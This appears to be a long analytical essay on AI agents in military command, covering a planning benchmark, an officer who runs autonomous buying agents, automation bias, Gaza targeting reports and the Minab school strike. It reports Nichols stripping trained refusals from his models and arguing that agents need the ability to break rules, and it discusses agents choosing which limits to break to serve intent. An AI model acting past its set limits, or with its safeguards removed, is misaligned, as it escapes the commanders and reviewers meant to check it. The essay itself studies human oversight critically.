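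Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as that a system is reliable in one role under stated conditions, or that its behaviour varies from run to run only within known limits. Testers would have to judge the steps an agent took as well as the result. The researchers treat the commander's order as one more message in ordinary language, and suggest altering such messages to see how much the agent's behaviour changes. An army would also give each piece of evidence an expiry date, because an agent that keeps memories changes even without new software.

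The strongest guarantee available is an executable constraint, a precise rule that other software checks before an action goes ahead. An army could use one to enforce a ban on firing outside a given area. But Richard and colleagues admit that a mission goal in ordinary language is too imprecise to check this way. Enforced as an executable constraint, a 5 percent limit would have left the ambulance waiting at the tree. So the machine's designer has to decide beforehand which limits it may break to serve the intent and which it may never break. A commander makes the same distinction for a captain, but mostly without having to say it, because the captain already knows that a time limit is more flexible than a ban on shooting prisoners.

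### Language models as planners

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the best measurement of how well current models work from a commander's guidance. It tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including a higher headquarters' order, intelligence reports and the commander's first guidance. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Another language model graded the briefs. It agreed only moderately with four trained planners, about as well as they agreed with one another.

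The best model got 62 percent of the requirements right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent when a single document stated the answer and 33 percent when the model had to infer it. At least 60 percent of failures were omissions. Models did fairly well at carrying forward the higher headquarters' mission and intent (66 percent) but badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before the coming decisions (31 percent).

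In one scenario, the United States protects civilians in Cuba. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote a brief that listed the regime's weaknesses in one place and called for the release of evidence of killings in another. The brief never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold, although the documents contained every fact needed to do so. An intent statement is meant to provide this link between a task and its purpose.

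The scores have no human baseline, because a human staff needs a week or more to write one such brief. The 62 percent therefore can't be compared with Shattuck's 53. The models also scored higher without the 3,000-word limit. More important, the test covers planning before anything has happened, but commanders write intent for when the plan has gone wrong.

Wilcox and Metcalf hold that better scores wouldn't matter, because mission command "is not subject to automation". They argue that a language model reasons from patterns in past data, while command requires guesses about situations without precedent. Their evidence is two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. In one, the software proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. In the other, about a Chinese cyber attack, it never raised the question of Taiwan. The students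 didn't either, so the exercise doesn't show a weakness specific to machines.

Their more useful objection concerns cases where a subordinate's initiative would need troops from the reserve or would in effect replace the operation's goal with a new one. A subordinate can't settle such a case from the local situation, because the answer depends on what else the superior wants the reserve for. This limits human initiative too, and it is a reason to give machines small missions with their own resources.

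### Nichols's basement

Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues most directly for treating agents as subordinates. He says the Pentagon should command its agents rather than "use" them, because "use" is a word for tools. He has practised this as a hobby since 2023. Dozens of agents on computers in his basement look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can, guided by his intent even when he is out of reach.

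Nichols judges a subordinate by whether it carries out the commander's intent when cut off. An agent that runs on a company's distant servers stops working when it loses its connection, or when the company and the government have a dispute, as happened in 2026 when federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's models. He therefore wants units to control their own models, which should be small enough to run on equipment they carry. He would use expendable models in places where the enemy might capture them.

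He acknowledges that accountability doesn't carry over to agents. A captain who receives authority must answer for using it, and a superior can retrain, relieve or punish a captain who fails. An agent has "no career to end", so the human commander must answer for everything it does, including the tasks it gives to further agents. Agents can also fail together, because many may run on the same model. If four company commanders each miss the intent 47 percent of the time, as on Shattuck's generous count, and their mistakes are independent, all four miss it together about 5 percent of the time. Four copies of a model with the same error rate that always answered alike would all miss it together 47 percent of the time. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but when all four copies are wrong, no neighbouring company is left to notice the mistake.

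Nichols's basement project is weak evidence about war. Buying a graphics card has a clear measure of success, and nobody is trying to deceive or destroy the buyer. Nichols says his failures cost him only money. He also argues that respecting the chain of command, which a June 2026 presidential memorandum demands of autonomous systems, requires the ability to break a rule as well as follow it. Yet he strips out the refusals that companies train into their models because they get in the way of his mission. He would have military engineers train the models on the law of war and officials test them before release. An army that removes refusals would still have to check that its agents object to an unlawful order, as it expects a captain to.

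His proposal is more cautious than his slogan. About six officers would each command a unit of agents for a year, with a staff of ten people that includes a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use kinetic force. Each unit would record its mission orders, the tasks its agents assigned and every human intervention. With those records, the officers could repeat Shattuck's experiment on their agents by giving them an order, making the plan unworkable and comparing the agents' choices with their own. They could test an agent on the same situation a hundred times by wiping its memory after each attempt, which they couldn't do with a company commander.

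## Whether people still decide when machines set the pace

Nichols's officers had time after each trial to compare their agents' choices with their own. In a war, an officer sees the machine's choice as a proposal on a screen, usually with more proposals waiting. The officer can still refuse, but that power is less useful the longer it takes to discover that a proposal is wrong.

The timing model left out this problem because it used a single local time for the leader on the spot, although approving and checking can take very different amounts of time. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to read a proposed strike and press a key, but 15 minutes to find a recent picture of the building and ask who uses it. If the target will leave in 2 minutes, the officer can approve the strike in time but can't check it, so the software has in effect chosen the target even though a person is in the loop.

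### Johnson's case for human judgement

Some scholars expect faster machines to make human commanders more important. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, bases this view on orientation, the step of Boyd's loop in which people work out what a situation means. Like Wilcox and Metcalf, he argues that extending patterns from past data is not enough in war, where the enemy tries to change the rules. For some events, such as a crisis between nuclear powers, there is hardly any past data. People facing something new can infer the most likely explanation from limited evidence.

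He also argues that data cannot settle some of the questions commanders face, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when to de-escalate. He concludes that people will matter more at every level of command. He rejects the compromise of automating small decisions and leaving large ones to people, because a small unit's mistake can set off a larger crisis.

The argument about data is weaker now. Johnson was writing about "narrow" systems, each trained for one task, and language models can now take in new facts in plain words and propose explanations for them. They still do this unevenly, and in the planning test described earlier they met only a third of the requirements that depended on inference. That is a good reason to keep officers involved today, but it doesn't show that software can never orient itself. The argument about values is stronger, because even with more accurate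 software, a commander would still have to decide how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth.

Johnson also borrows a dilemma from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so people on the spot need freedom to respond. In a tightly coupled system, each step immediately sets off the next, and a response directed from the centre is quicker. Fast, interlinked military software is both complex and tightly coupled. An officer whose drones start attacking a friendly unit needs the freedom to work out why but doesn't have the time.

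People may not be able to supply the extra judgement needed. Johnson expects that junior leaders will assess the software's reliability and ethics during a fight, and decide when somebody should adjust it. He thinks the burden will probably be too great. Like Bateman, he fears that senior commanders will take over, leaving armies with more generals making tactical decisions from afar and fewer "strategic corporals", the Marine general Charles Krulak's name for junior leaders whose choices have political consequences.

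### Practice and judgement

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, doubt that armies will keep producing the judgement that Johnson relies on. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Officers develop this ability partly by making decisions, so software that decides for them also takes away their practice.

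They describe three ways this happens. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which becomes a habit when officers do it every day. The second is what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which headquarters that use similar models all miss the same deception. The third is that designers build political and ethical choices into the software, where commanders can't see them. The threshold that hides doubtful vehicles from a platoon leader's screen would be an example.

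Bateman feared that captains would never learn to decide because a battalion commander did it for them. On this newer account, a lieutenant can lose the habit of deciding by relying on a tablet, even when no superior interferes and the chain of command works as the manual describes. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* similarly argues that an officer who works out a decision from doctrine has to reconstruct the situation and so comes to own the judgement, while an officer who gets a digested answer from a language model may approve something he or she never understood.

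This argument is persuasive about officers who take their answers from AI, but less so about AI in general, because peacetime officers have never had much practice at real decisions and software could give them more. A captain could fight a simulated enemy every evening, make a plan and only then see what the model would have done. Vandergriff complained that training centres teach soldiers to repeat techniques, but he was describing an army without such tools. Whether officers get more or less practice probably depends on whether they have to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

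Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's remedies include making commanders write out their reasoning for later audit, training officers to challenge the software, and keeping a way of working without it. All of these take time, and armies buy the software hoping to save time. However, the audits and training can happen between operations.

### Experiments on deference

In an earlier study of automation bias in security decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more inclined to defer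 to AI. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anybody, and their participants were members of the public with no lives at stake.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will choose future generals and admirals. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, each officer read nine versions of a scenario about a war with a major power and rated, from one to five, how far they would trust an AI-enhanced technology as a partner. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology across the scenarios. The officers trusted it more when it was not lethal, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out strikes autonomously.

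A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is a little worrying, because today's cadets will be the lieutenants using the software in the next few years.

Neither survey measured automation bias. The trust an officer reports on a questionnaire may not predict how carefully that officer checks targets at three in the morning with 40 waiting. The officers were also a convenience sample and don't represent the whole force.

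Johnson's evidence on time pressure is older. He takes his definition of automation bias from a 1999 study and cites a 2004 paper for his claim that people defer to machines more when a task is demanding, hurried and stressful. That finding plausibly applies to today's targeting cells, but both papers predate software that explains its recommendations in fluent prose. Such explanations could make errors easier to spot or make bad advice more convincing.

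Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a more alarming figure, from research indicating that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The figure is serious if it counts only wrong recommendations, but it means little if it counts all of them. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An officer who accepts 80 may have rejected every wrong one, or may have accepted 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 64 of the 80 right ones. To find out whether its officers still decide, an army has to insert known errors among the recommendations and count how many the officers reject.

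### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *The Autonomous Conductor*, an article from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, repeats the claim that people made some targeting decisions in as little as 20 seconds and in practice confirmed only that the person the software had picked was male. The claim comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which quoted intelligence officers anonymously.

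The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

The reply describes what the rules required and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. Officers can be required to examine a target independently without being given the time to do it. If the officers are right, their check could catch the software's error only when it had picked a woman or a girl. A man wrongly linked to an armed group would always pass. An officer checking targets this way has formal authority over life and death but exercises very little judgement.

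Pressures other than time also affect decisions. Project Ploughshares cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "action bias", people's tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. It also cites researchers at the University of Southern Denmark who argue that people who see only a few options on a screen find it hard to choose anything else. If the software offers only a choice of weapons, an officer with plenty of time may still never consider leaving the target alone.

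### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven system. Maven combines satellite images with other intelligence, suggests targets and helps planners choose weapons.

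The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that, judging by commercial satellite images, walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they logged them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. NDTV also repeats a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since an image from 2019 ought to show the pitch.

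Accounts differ on whether AI was a cause. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI or other software was to blame, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the same day reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

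A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the strongest case that the software was not at fault. Former officials said that the base would have been on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. Human reviewers would have checked the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Even an internet search could have revealed the school, so more automation might have prevented the strike.

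In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation put more emphasis on AI's role. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe a cascade of preventable failures, including outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. They also say the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

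These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because nearly all of them begin with a database entry that nobody had corrected. If Maven read that entry and recommended the site, people made the original error and the software passed it on as if it were new analysis. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a similar analysis, which blames old data combined with a greatly accelerated process and explicitly clears the language model. It is still unknown whether anyone would have checked the entry more carefully if a colleague had recommended the site.

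Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anybody checks the result.

### What a strike rate shows

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone had to judge each target, because many people review targets at the same time and may finish long before the first missile flies. The average review time is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each has, divided by the number of targets. Twenty people working 12 hours each on 1,000 targets would have about 14 minutes per target, and 200 people would have nearly two and a half hours.

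Average review time is also weak evidence of how long reviewers spent on any one target. They might reasonably spend a minute on a missile launcher in the desert and save their time for buildings in towns, so even a high average wouldn't prove that somebody spent five minutes on the school.

Another official figure suggests that much of the first day's work was done in advance. The Turkish magazine article *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, in Ekonomist, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that Maven had helped direct munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. If the two figures count the same things, about half of those targets were attacked on the first of the four days. That looks more like an attacker working through a prepared list than a machine finding new targets at a steady pace. O'Connor adds that the American commander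 reportedly told Washington in July that the list was mostly exhausted.

The rate does show how much reviewing the campaign needed. If a staff of fixed size has to approve twice as many targets by the same deadline, each target gets half the time, however quickly software proposes them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. The investigators' statement that the order compressed the timetable is better evidence that people were rushed at Minab.

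More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look outside the database. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the entry would still have seen a Guard facility. Some analysts knew that the site had changed, but their remarks never reached the targeting database, and faster targeting software did not fix that.

### What initiative means for a lieutenant

Theo Lipsky, also writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks that if every platoon leader consults the same model, it will centralise an army much as orders from the top would. The model may predict with high confidence what the enemy will do when a sergeant can see the enemy doing something else, and leaders may believe the model instead. Lipsky doubts that a young lieutenant will resist software that everyone around them treats as a genius.

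A lieutenant may also sensibly defer to the software while suspecting it is wrong. A lieutenant who follows it and hits the wrong building shares the blame with whoever bought, trained and approved it, but one who overrides it and lets an enemy gun escape has to explain that alone. To change this incentive, the army would have to protect lieutenants who refuse a recommendation for good reasons, even when the recommendation turns out to have been right.

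Initiative then often means declining to act, whereas the Prussian regulations mostly concerned officers who acted without waiting. Johnson cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. (Johnson calls the warning a launch directive, which overstates it.) He also cites a 2003 incident in which a Patriot battery's software misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy. The operators had the authority to stop the machine but failed to correct the error, and an American F-18 pilot died. An army that wants more officers like Petrov has to let them practise disagreeing with the software, and occasionally accept the consequences when they are wrong.

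Project Ploughshares reports that Russia introduced its new command software, Svod, partly because its officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. The system gives commanders and forward units a shared picture so that lower levels can respond faster. Such software might give an army without a tradition of mission command some of the speed that mission command offers. The army's junior officers would still have trouble when the software was wrong, because reacting quickly to a screen is not the same as exercising judgement.

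### Who answers for an error

Under mission command, subordinates are free to change an order but must answer for doing so. Holding them responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to judge whether to change it.

Current rules give little guidance on how much time a person needs to make a decision. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with the British one of "appropriate human oversight". The American directive concerns the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, while Maven is planning software. The missiles at Minab could have met such a standard and still destroyed a school, because the mistake was in the choice of target.

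Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but if that person had only a few minutes and a database that listed the school as a base, the more important decisions came earlier. Those were the decisions to set the deadline, cut the staff who might have objected, and leave the analysts' remarks in a separate system. A commander who gives reviewers more targets than they can check has decided to accept unchecked targets, and should answer for that choice even if a reviewer approved each one. Lawfare similarly argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment.

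Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an analysis from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, considers whether anybody consciously accepted the risk of the error. A hurried reviewer who trusted the database probably did not, but a superior who knew that the checks had become a formality has a weaker defence. United Nations investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

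The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview transcript, states that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the US responsible. By October the government had announced no compensation for the families. The full investigation began in March, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, people familiar with the matter expected the Pentagon to hold back the report until after the 3 November elections. By 26 November it had still not released its findings.

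The report could show how many people reviewed the Minab entry, how long they spent on it and what was on their screens. Those details would reveal more about human control than any strike rate. A provision in a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and the 30 days won't begin while that remains its position.
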